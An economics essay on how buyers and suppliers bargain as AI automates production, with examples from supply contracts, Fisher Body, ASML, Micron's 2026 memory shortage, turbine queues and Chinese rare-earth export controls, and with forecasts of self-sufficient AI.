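To support the motor plant for three years at $5,410 a set, the robot maker would have to commit about $162 million. It could reduce its minimum commitment to about $72 million by guaranteeing only the cost of the plant, about $24 million a year, and paying $3,000 for each set it takes. The supplier would still recover its investment if demand disappeared.

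Guarantees like these helped to expand capacity early in the AI build-out. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, the investor David Cahn describes suppliers of generators and cooling systems that hesitated to double their capacity because they feared ending up with too much. Cloud companies responded by promising to buy many years of supply. Data centre developers started building only after signing leases of 15 or 20 years, structured so that the rent alone would repay their investment. The cloud companies thus took on the risk that demand would fall or the buildings would lose their value.

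Even with a guarantee, the supplier has to trust that the buyer will be able to pay. If the buyer guarantees 70 for a plant that costs 60, and the supplier would get nothing if the buyer failed, the supplier should build only if it thinks the buyer is at least 86% likely to survive. A general fall in demand for AI would be especially damaging, because the buyer might fail just when the supplier could find no other customers. A guarantee to a motor maker doesn't secure the magnets it needs, so the buyer may need separate agreements further up the supply chain.

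### Long-term price formulas

A long-term contract can protect both sides from hold-up by setting future prices. With a fixed price, the supplier bears the risk that its costs will rise, and it may break the contract if they rise far enough. Klein and colleagues describe how Westinghouse cancelled uranium supply contracts in the 1970s. Nearly three years later, lawsuits were still unresolved, and customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised.

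Under a *cost-plus* formula, the buyer takes on that risk by paying the supplier's costs plus an agreed margin. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. The contract also capped prices at what Fisher's other customers paid and what other manufacturers charged, and sent price disputes to arbitration.

Then demand for closed cars rose sharply. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors came to think the price was too high, because Fisher now made many more bodies with the same capital. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924 and took over the rest of the company in 1926. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed this account, so it is weak evidence that Fisher exploited its customer, but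 it does show how hard it is to write a formula that still suits both sides after production changes.

This particular formula would also have discouraged automation, because its definition of cost excluded interest on capital. The supplier received $117.60 for each $100 it spent on labour. Suppose a machine could replace that labour for $50 in interest. The supplier would save $100 in wages but lose $117.60 in revenue and pay the $50 itself, leaving it $67.60 worse off.

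Firms usually rely on the prospect of future business to stop each other from exploiting gaps in contracts. Suppose a supplier could gain 30 by exploiting a gap but earns an extra 5 a year by behaving well. Ignoring interest, it gains more from behaving well only if it expects more than six further years of business. If it expects the robot maker to replace it in three years, behaving well has to earn it more than an extra 10 a year. Rapid automation could therefore weaken trust between firms at the same time as it makes contracts harder to write.

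### Shared ownership

The two firms could also form a joint venture that receives the whole gain of 100. If each pays 30 towards the plant and gets half the gain, each makes 20, and they have no price to argue about later.

Sharing the risk this way works only if both sides can measure the gain. The robot maker might reduce the venture's profit by overcharging it for software. Someone also has to make the decisions the agreement doesn't cover, and a company with a large stake doesn't necessarily get to make them. General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher in 1919, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept control.

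For Grossman and Hart, ownership means the right to make those decisions. Giving that right to the buyer protects the buyer's investments but can weaken the supplier's. Suppose the supplier's engineers could develop an improvement at a cost of 7 that adds 10 to the joint gain. If the supplier controls the plant and could earn 6 from the improvement without the robot maker, it expects half of the 10 plus half of the 6, or 8, so it develops the improvement. If the robot maker controls the plant and the supplier could earn nothing alone, the supplier expects only 5 and doesn't develop it.

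Control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters much more, while separate ownership works better when both sides' investments matter. Grossman and Hart find some support for this in insurance. Keeping a customer depends more on the agent's effort in property and casualty insurance than in life insurance, and agents who owned their client lists brought in about 65% of property and casualty premiums but only 12% of life premiums. Williamson concluded in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that common ownership becomes more attractive as buyer and supplier grow more dependent on each other. An automated firm that buys its supplier would still need the engineers whose knowledge made the supplier valuable, and they would have less reason to improve a plant they no longer controlled.

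## How automated firms can do without a supplier

A robot maker that can't agree on terms with its motor supplier, or can't persuade it to build another plant, can redesign the robot, buy motors elsewhere, take over the supplier, make the motors itself, or sell AI to the supplier to automate its work. Most of these options take months or years, and the cost of the delay determines how much the supplier can charge.

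### The highest price a supplier can get

Let v be the profit that an input adds each month, after the cost of making it. Replacing the supplier costs F and takes T months. If the supplier stops selling, the buyer spends F and loses v in every month until the replacement is ready. The most it would pay to avoid this is therefore about

F + vT

With v = $2 billion, T = 18 and F = $10 billion, the limit is $46 billion, of which $36 billion is the cost of waiting.

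Like any outside option, bypass changes the split only if the supplier would otherwise get more than bypass allows. Suppose the input stays useful for five years and adds $120 billion in total. Two equally patient sides would get $60 billion each, but the option of bypass limits the supplier to $46 billion. If the input stays useful for only three years, the supplier's half is $36 billion, which is already below that limit, so the buyer's threat to bypass the supplier doesn't affect the split.

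A supplier that sells by the month may keep delivering while the buyer prepares a replacement. The robot maker's supplier could charge almost $2 billion a month for the 18 months this takes, collecting about $36 billion before it loses the customer. To keep the customer for five years, it would have to charge less than about $240 million a month, because at any higher price, switching would save the robot maker more over the last 42 months than the $10 billion the replacement costs. The lower price would bring in only about $14 billion over the five years, so the supplier earns more by charging the high price. The robot maker never stops production, but it loses profit and spends $10 billion on a replacement that a long-term contract could have made unnecessary.

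A buyer can also start on a replacement before any dispute. Halfway through, with half the money spent, the most it would pay to keep the supplier is the remaining $5 billion plus nine months of lost profit, or $23 billion in total.

Faster growth raises v, because a larger firm loses more in each month of delay, while better AI shortens T:

| Case | v per month | T | Limit, with F = $10 billion |
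|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 billion | 18 months | $46 billion |
| Faster growth | $4 billion | 18 months | $82 billion |
| Better AI | $2 billion | 6 months | $22 billion |
| Both | $4 billion | 6 months | $34 billion |
| Much faster growth and better AI | $6 billion | 6 months | $46 billion |

The value of the input can also rise during the wait. If v starts at $2 billion and doubles every year, the limit for an 18-month wait is about $73 billion. Shortening the wait to a year removes the most expensive months and lowers the limit to about $45 billion.

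### Redesigns and rival sources

A firm needs engineers, testing and new tooling to redesign a product, but it doesn't need anyone else's consent. Manufacturers already redesign products to get rid of work that only people can do. Robots are bad at handling floppy cables, so electric car makers use rigid conductors, which machines can stack and bolt, for many high-voltage connections. Refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the walls instead of fitting sheets of it.

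Redesigned products are often somewhat worse. Ferrite magnets, for example, make a robot's motors heavier. Suppose a redesign costs $1 billion, takes six months and permanently reduces the input's value by 10%, or $200 million a month. Over five years, the buyer would lose $12 billion during the wait and another $10.8 billion afterwards. With the cost of the redesign, the total is about $24 billion, roughly half of the $46 billion the buyer would otherwise be willing to pay. The most the supplier can charge depends on the buyer's cheapest alternative.

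Switching to another seller is the quickest solution if that seller already makes the part and has spare capacity. If the seller has to build a plant, the buyer has to wait for construction. The new seller may also depend on the same upstream supplier as the old one. For example, a second motor maker helps little if both makers need magnets under the same Chinese export licence.

The wait is longest when nobody else knows how to make the input. The scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story* imagines that China starts 15 years behind in lithography and advances at twice ASML's historical speed. At that pace, China would need seven and a half years to reach ASML's starting position, and 15 years to catch up if ASML kept advancing at its old speed. These assumptions come from a fictional story, but they illustrate why a buyer might pay a great deal. At $2 billion a month, a wait of seven and a half years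 would cost $180 billion.

### Buying the supplier

A takeover gives the buyer the supplier's plant, customers and engineers at once. But the supplier's owners, like ASML's shareholders, can add the same $46 billion to the price. If the supplier's business with other customers is worth $30 billion, they could hold out for up to $76 billion.

Governments may also have to approve the deal. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion but gave up in February 2022 after regulators objected. The failed attempt took 17 months, about as long as replacing the supplier takes in the main example. Even a completed takeover doesn't add capacity until the buyer automates or expands the plant, which still needs people in the meantime.

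### Making the input

A firm that makes its own input needs a plant, suppliers for it and the knowledge to run it. Many firms take on only part of this work. Google designs its own AI chips, but TSMC remains the bottleneck for producing them, as Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, pointed out in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

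Lee worried mainly that replacing such a supplier would require knowledge that nobody has written down. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. But training AI on that knowledge requires access to the plants, which a supplier in a dispute would be unlikely to give.

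AI can shorten research much more easily than construction. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes to measure how much physical technology would advance in one calendar year once AI did all the intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. Suppose copying an input takes 15 years of such progress, plus two calendar years to build the plant. If AI makes ten years of progress a year, the wait is three and a half years, and even at 100 it is more than two, because the plant still takes two years to build.

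Kaveh (2026) similarly argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that a superintelligence couldn't copy global supply chains almost overnight, because moving that much material around the world takes a long time, however clever the planner. This is a good objection to scenarios that take weeks, but a much weaker one to scenarios that take several years. Robots that build plants faster would also shorten construction.

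### Suppliers that automate themselves

If AI can do a supplier's work, the supplier may automate, and the buyer may not need to replace it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects chip plants and the makers of their equipment to race to automate as soon as AI can handle every part of the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, because the industry is open to new technology and sells little directly to consumers. If some suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could try to make the inputs themselves.

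Lee was less sure that a chip plant would gain much from automation. It would save thousands of salaries, but the plant might not run much faster, and most of its routine work is probably automated already. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a shortage of trained workers is a regular obstacle to building chip plants in the United States. Cotra added that the gain would come mainly from building more plants, since TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but suspected that the shortage was of Taiwanese expertise. If he is right, robots that do only the routine work would not help much.

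Automation can end a supplier's labour shortage without reducing its market power. A single seller that faces the earlier demand of Q = 1 − P and has a unit cost of 0.4 maximises its profit by charging 0.7 and selling 0.3. If automation lowers the unit cost to 0.1, the seller charges 0.55 and sells 0.45. Output rises by half, but the markup also rises, from 0.3 to 0.45, and profit more than doubles. Competing sellers with the same automated plants would together supply 0.9.

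A company that sells AI may not keep control of the production that its AI makes possible. Forethought suggests that if American AI helps German factories build robots that can build more robots, each new generation will also start out in Germany. The AI companies might try to buy the factories over time, or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy the technology. But a supplier that expected such restrictions would have more reason to choose another company's AI.

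### Could an automated core supply itself?

If automated firms replaced enough suppliers, they might form an industrial core that makes nearly everything it needs. Automated mines, metalworks and factories would produce wire, sheet metal, motors and machine tools, and use them to build more mines and factories. The core would still buy a few inputs, such as chips and rare earths, which supporters of the idea compare to vitamins.

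Supporters argue that such a core would escape the 1/(1−x) rule because it would need little from the slow parts of the economy. The core could also be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, since much of that sector makes consumer goods. Economies have restructured to get around shortages before. When factories competed with farms for workers, farm machinery freed people to move to the factories.

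The plan depends on AI that can build and adjust production lines very reliably. If a line has 1,000 steps and each works 99.99% of the time, a product gets through without a fault about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that falls to 37%. Supporters think that poor engineering explains much of the failure to automate factories fully, and that AI could improve it.

Critics object that almost every product depends on the same staples, such as steel, concrete and copper wire, which are rarely more than three steps away in any supply chain. A core in the Australian outback would therefore have to make nearly all the staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world does, which would take an economy at least as big as a large country's. An economy that size would contain most sectors, and the 1/(1−x) rule would apply inside it.

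This objection is convincing about the size of the core but less so about its growth. Needing steel holds the core back only while people have to make it. Once the core has automated steelworks, it can make more steel as it grows, and the rule limits it only through the tasks that people still do. Supporters concede that the rule would hold at first, until the core had automated enough of its supply chains.

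The case for doing without suppliers is weakest for the "vitamins", inputs that could stop the automated core's growth however little they cost. If the core uses 1% of the world's supply of a metal and doubles in size every year, it will need the entire supply in less than seven years unless producers expand. The seller can also base its price on what the core would lose without the metal. If the core earns $2 billion a month and spends $20 million of that on the metal, that loss is still about $2 billion a month.

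Much therefore depends on the smallest set of industries that could sustain itself with achievable technology, and neither side gives an estimate. Binder's industry tables can't resolve this, because an industry can look well supplied in them even if only one company makes a machine it uses.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's idea of *self-sufficient AI* is close to a self-contained core that also makes its own chips. It means a population of AI systems that, together with the robots, mines, power plants and factories that sustain it, could keep growing even if every human died. The AI must be able to do all this work, and people must also have put it in charge of the work. This requires full automation of everything AI needs, but not of everything people need.

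Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, distinguishes three stages by asking what would happen if people left a sector:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming is not there yet. Tractors make farms far more productive, but without people they would stand idle.
- **Parity** comes when removing the AI would slow a sector more than removing all the people. People may still be better at many important tasks.
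- **Supremacy** comes when removing people would increase output. Computer chess is already at this stage, because a human partner only uses up resources.

She applies the stages to AI research and to *AI production*, which covers chips, chip plants, their equipment, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. In April 2026, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* puts her date for research parity at early 2030.

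According to Planned Obsolescence, production would follow because the AI from this process could learn physical skills from far less data. Reaching the three stages would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

Cotra (2026) has since revised her view of AI research in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which discusses a METR report that found capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. She takes this as a sign of much shorter timelines and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence is about research, and faster research brings automated production closer only to the extent that better AI can speed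 up factories, mines and robot building.

Other forecasts for the physical economy are later:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of about 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance of never |

Erdil's date comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. He expects that going from a robot with all the relevant human abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones will take 10 to 20 years. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee attributes this partly to thin profit margins,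 so the example is less relevant to chip plants, where the rewards for automation are far larger.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about the last few jobs. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work, with a person nearby to do the rest. A mine in Chile would need someone in Chile, and across the economy such jobs would employ millions of people. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots could take over the leftover tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people and would like researchers to track that number.

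The early stages matter less for bargaining than they might seem to. If AI production had just reached adequacy and could run at 5% of its normal output without people, a walkout by all its workers would still cut output by 95%. Even supremacy would end only the dependence on labour. Cotra defines the stages for whole sectors, and a sector can do without people while one firm in it still depends on another. For example, ASML could run without employees and still refuse to sell its machines.

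### A bloc that stops trading

Countries can bypass suppliers too. Davidson, in Forethought's essay, asks whether a country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the others and outgrow them. He assumes that AI makes larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy with output Y grows at rate kY, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. If two blocs with 60% and 40% of world output grow separately, the larger one has grown almost 200-fold by the time it reaches 99% of world output, while the smaller one has tripled.

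The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70%. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half. A sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, as in the earlier example, but he considers a gradual separation more likely. The leading bloc's output would then keep rising, but more slowly than with trade. The bloc might not have to separate at all, since a credible threat to do so could win it a favourable trade deal.

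The argument depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If the larger bloc's output falls to a third and the smaller bloc's falls to half, a lead of 60 to 40 becomes a tie at 20 each. The loss may also last longer than Davidson suggests. In his equation, an economy cut to a third of its size grows at a third of its former rate, so outgrowing the others would take three times as long unless it could quickly rebuild what it used to import. A bloc that includes the makers of lithography machines and advanced chips would lose less than the United States alone, but it would still need a source of rare earths.

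Davidson is most uncertain about whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Other countries could take robots apart or train their own AI on the answers of American models. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling abroad, and the government would have to block many of those sales. He thinks a coordinated bloc might manage this but leaves open whether it would try.

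### A company that tries to outgrow the world

Davidson also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. He assumes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company's capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

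After eight months of monthly doubling, the company would have $256 trillion, short of the $400 trillion it needs. Davidson thinks monthly doubling is unlikely soon after AI matches human abilities, and expects physical capital to double about once a year at that stage. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that it would be better to base the estimate on the AI available after a rapid burst of software progress, which makes the scenario more plausible. He still calls the scenario unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

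The calculation leaves out suppliers. At the start, the company would own about a quarter of one percent of the world's physical capital, so it would have to buy many of its inputs from the firms it was trying to overtake. With each doubling, it would have to buy about twice as many magnets, chips and machine tools, unless it had already learned to make them. Suppliers that understood the plan could refuse to sell, or demand shares in the company. If even one input took ten months to replace, the company would lose its entire lead.

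## What chip, memory and power suppliers did as AI demand rose

AI companies have already faced a milder version of this problem. Cloud companies were committing roughly $650 billion to US AI infrastructure in a single year, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. Much of that money went on memory chips, processors and power equipment, whose makers could not expand nearly as fast as demand.

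These cases are only loosely comparable to full automation. AI companies have automated much of their coding but still employ people for most other work, and their chip and memory suppliers already use a lot of automation. The cases are better evidence of how suppliers treat a rich customer in a hurry than of how much human labour slows suppliers down. Contract terms are also often secret. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that such documents omit private deals.

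Plant capacity use and price differences between buyers help distinguish a physical shortage from hard bargaining. In a shortage, plants run at full capacity and all buyers face roughly the same price. A supplier that is bargaining may hold back goods it could ship, or charge the highest prices to the customers who would lose the most without them.

### Memory at four times the price

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI processors, and most of the ordinary memory in servers, phones and cars. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter to 28 May, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. Its production costs rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion, so about 98% of the extra revenue was gross profit. If memory cost the same to make in both years, Micron sold about 10% more of it at about four times the price. Memory usually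 gets cheaper to make, so volume probably grew somewhat more and the price somewhat less.

Changes within a single quarter give a cleaner estimate of the elasticity of supply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, reports that Micron's price for DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose about 60% from one quarter to the next, while its DRAM revenue rose 67%. Volume therefore grew only about 4%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1, as in the earlier example of steel mills that can only add overtime.

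More money could not have ended the memory shortage quickly, because cleanrooms take years to build and skilled labour is scarce. Micron expects the first output from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027 and plans to open a second in late 2028. Its quarterly revenue reached $54.2 billion with a gross margin of 87%, and it expected supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

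Micron's accounts also show who paid the high prices:

| Micron business unit | Gross margin, spring 2025 | Gross margin, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | 58% | 83% |
| Core data centre | 38% | 87% |
| Phones and PCs | 24% | 87% |
| Cars and embedded devices | 26% | 79% |

Micron's margin on phone and PC memory caught up with and then overtook its margin on sales to the big cloud companies. If Micron had charged each customer according to what that customer stood to lose, the cloud companies would probably have paid the highest markups. The comparison is rough because Micron's business units sell different products, but the pattern looks much more like a general shortage than like a supplier exploiting its most desperate customers.

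Three sellers could still prolong a shortage by building slowly. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Micron's September earnings call, says the company plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second. It had planned $27 billion for the whole of 2026, and most of the increase is for new buildings. But Micron could afford much more. Its operations brought in $44 billion of cash in one quarter, and it has promised to return all its excess cash to shareholders. Memory makers have good reason to be cautious, since they have repeatedly built too much and prices have then collapsed. The shortage of 2026 was physical, but it is harder to say how much of any shortage in 2029 would be physical and how much would come from sellers choosing to build slowly.

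### Phones and PCs gave way first

AI companies got more memory partly because other buyers got less. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files, according to a forecast by the research firm IDC described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025. It expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million.

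Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, a record drop that IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to memory costs. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's PC and phone unit was the company's only unit to ship less memory in its latest quarter, even though the unit's margin was 88%.

Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the fall in the whole market, partly because some phones that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. Apple's shipments should fall by only 2.8% in 2027. IDC's figures imply that the average phone will cost $682 in 2027, about 50% more than in 2025.

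A shortage delays the buyers who gain least from the scarce input, and in 2026 those were rarely AI companies. An automated firm with very profitable uses for memory could keep growing for some time by outbidding phone makers. But once AI companies have bought nearly all the memory that other buyers will give up, their growth depends on new memory factories.

IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. Gangwar mentions reports that the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

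### Contracts with a floor and a ceiling

Memory suppliers and their customers bargained over future supply. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 agreements with customers including four large cloud companies and nine smaller car suppliers. The agreements run for five years, and customers must pay even if they don't take the chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that the contracts guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue, and that customers backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements worth about $150 billion, some running to 2031, and customers' financial commitments had grown to $32 billion.

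Each of the June agreements set a price ceiling and a price floor. The ceiling is close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and exists partly because Micron's biggest customers resisted further increases. The floor is high enough to keep Micron's gross margin above its highest quarterly level in any earlier boom, which was in the low 60s percent.

A negotiation over tens of billions of dollars thus ended in agreement without any known interruption of supply, and it may have shortened the shortage. Micron's finance chief said the agreements made the company certain enough of demand to start on new plants, which must be started years before they are needed. Deposits and purchase guarantees, the remedies for underinvestment described earlier, seem to have worked here.

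The agreements are less helpful to firms that don't have one. By September, customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its negotiations were about 2028. Micron estimates that a humanoid robot needs ten times as much memory as a car that can steer and brake under a driver's supervision. A robot maker starting large-scale production in 2027 would have to compete for the remaining output, and would probably wait longer than a cloud company that had paid a deposit in 2026.

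### Measuring concentration

One might expect suppliers with the fewest competitors to charge the most. Akimitsu, in the August 2026 paper on AI supply chains, measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each participant's share of the market and adds up the results:

index = 10,000 × (s1² + s2² + …)

A market split equally among four firms has an index of 2,500, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

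| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
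| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration is lowest for AI models and cloud computing and much higher for chipmaking and minerals. The data vary in quality. The figures for models come from a single platform that routes requests to different companies, while the gallium figure comes from official production statistics. The minerals index counts each country as one participant, even if it has many competing companies. Unless the Chinese government restricts exports, a robot maker that can buy from 20 competing Chinese refineries is in a much stronger position than one that faces a single seller.

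The index is a poor guide to prices. The same three companies dominated memory in 2025 and 2026, but Micron's gross margin rose from 38% to 85% within a year because demand increased. Akimitsu accepts that a high market share does not always give a firm the power to raise prices, for example when new competitors can easily enter the market or the buyer is also powerful.

Akimitsu considers losing a concentrated input a greater danger than paying more for it. This is convincing for gallium, which is a negligible part of a chip's cost, but much less so for memory. A Bank of America analyst estimates that memory now accounts for about 35% of spending on AI infrastructure. If memory prices have risen fourfold and nothing else has changed, the same equipment costs about 36% more, and a fixed budget buys about a quarter less of it. High memory prices could therefore slow a company's plans even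 if it can get every chip it orders.

### Why ASML has not taken its customers' profits

ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and its largest machines cost about $400 million each, according to Gizmodo's *How the Biggest Monopoly in AI Is Keeping Its Throne in 2026*. Yet its gross margin in 2025 was about 53%, while Nvidia's was above 70%, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Micron, which has two strong competitors, now earns far more on each dollar of sales than ASML.

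Part of the explanation is ASML's place in the supply chain. ASML sells machines to chip manufacturers, mainly TSMC, and TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, so ASML can bargain directly over TSMC's gains but not Nvidia's. ASML also depends heavily on one customer because TSMC holds about 90% of the contracts to manufacture the most advanced chips, and this strengthens TSMC's bargaining position.

Lithography machines also last for years. Suppose TSMC has 200 of them and wants 20 more. If ASML refused to sell, TSMC would lose the output of the 20 new machines but could keep running the 200 it has. The monthly loss v in the earlier formula for a supplier's highest price, F + vT, would therefore cover only the extra production. By contrast, a memory maker that stopped deliveries would soon stop all its customers' production of new servers. ASML could do more damage by refusing to service machines it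 had already sold, but it would then have trouble persuading anyone to build another plant around its equipment.

The prospect of future sales gives ASML a reason to avoid such threats. Chipmakers design their plants and processes around its machines years in advance and expect to buy the next generation too. Memory makers also sell to the same customers year after year, but their prices still quadrupled. Repeated dealing may explain why suppliers honour contracts and avoid sudden threats, but it doesn't keep prices low when supply is short across the whole market.

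Customers have also invested in ASML. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of the company and to contribute €1.38 billion to its research, including work on EUV. The funding helped pay for EUV and may have sped up its development, while the shares gave the customers part of any later profit. They have since sold most or all of those shares, so the deal helps explain why EUV machines exist more than why they don't cost more today.

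Finally, ASML depends on specialised suppliers of its own. It bought the companies that made its light sources and took a 24.9% stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. If Zeiss could claim half of any price increase, ASML would gain less from charging more, but it would still gain. And if a shortage of optics limits the number of machines, ASML's price should be higher. Dependence on suppliers therefore explains ASML's slow expansion better than it explains its moderate prices.

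TSMC's restraint on prices is at least as puzzling, since its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. But a much higher price would give its customers a stronger reason to finance Samsung or Intel, its closest rivals. According to the OECD, Intel has begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. A rival can limit what TSMC charges over a decade without matching it today. A supplier that expected AI to transform the economy within two years would have much less reason to keep its prices down.

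TSMC has a 90% share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory. When its plants are full, customers across the industry may have to wait for chips, even if they agree on the price at once.

### Queues for electricity

A data centre that has all its chips can also lack power. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova lets customers pay to reserve a production slot before they make a firm order. At the end of 2025 it had about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations and planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, a queue of roughly four years.

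The reservation payments raise money for the manufacturer and discourage customers from joining several queues at once, but they don't cause the wait. Only more factories can shorten it for everyone. A data centre owner can pay another customer to give up a place in the queue, but that delays another power station.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are scarce too. In *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains*, Edmonds (2026), who manages transformer supply at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy, attributes longer delivery times to rising demand and limited access to materials. Customers used to order after finishing most of a project's design, but he advises them to order during the design. He also cites a survey in which 92% of data centre leaders named grid constraints as the main cause of delay, and 44% reported waits of more than four years for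 a connection. These figures need some caution because Edmonds doesn't name the survey and works for a supplier that benefits from early orders.

Hitachi Energy uses an AI system to read customers' technical and legal documents, which cuts the time needed to extract their requirements by more than half. This speeds up finalizing an order, but production of the transformer still depends on when materials and a place in the factory become available.

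Much of the delay in supplying power comes from connecting to the grid and building transmission lines, not from equipment makers. According to studies that Akimitsu cites, a new US power station typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits on the growth of data centres.

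Power therefore shows the clearest signs of delayed AI projects. Most of the known causes are full factories and slow approvals, and there is little evidence that sellers withheld equipment to get a better price. Data centre owners can avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, but this adds to demand for turbines.

### Helium, gallium and rare earths

Chipmakers need helium, and about 30% of the world's supply came from one complex, Ras Laffan in Qatar. Iranian attacks damaged it during the Iran war, and a major supplier said it could no longer fulfil its contracts. Prices rose sharply, though the market had been in surplus the year before. Stored helium, recycling and long-term contracts gave chipmakers some time. Production could not restart immediately even if ships could leave the Persian Gulf again, as Axios reports, so chipmakers could not have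 recovered the lost supply by agreeing to a higher price.

China's export controls limit the supply of some metals even though its refineries still work. China began requiring export licenses for gallium, which chipmakers use, in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply.

In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets, and for magnets that contain them. In October it announced much wider controls, which it suspended for a year in November as part of a deal with the United States, while the April rules stayed in place. In exchange for the suspension, the US government lowered a tariff on Chinese goods and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

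A robot maker could not have offered those concessions. Bargaining theory predicts quick agreement when a buyer can compensate a seller for the gain at stake, but here the buyer isn't a party to the negotiation. Even a firm that would pay ten times the normal price for magnets has to wait while two governments negotiate over tariffs and chips. The two-month extension of the pause in November 2026, followed by the announcement of new licences for robot joints, also makes it hard for firms to plan. Of the suppliers to the AI build-out, a government that controls export licences comes closest to a holdout that delays automation.

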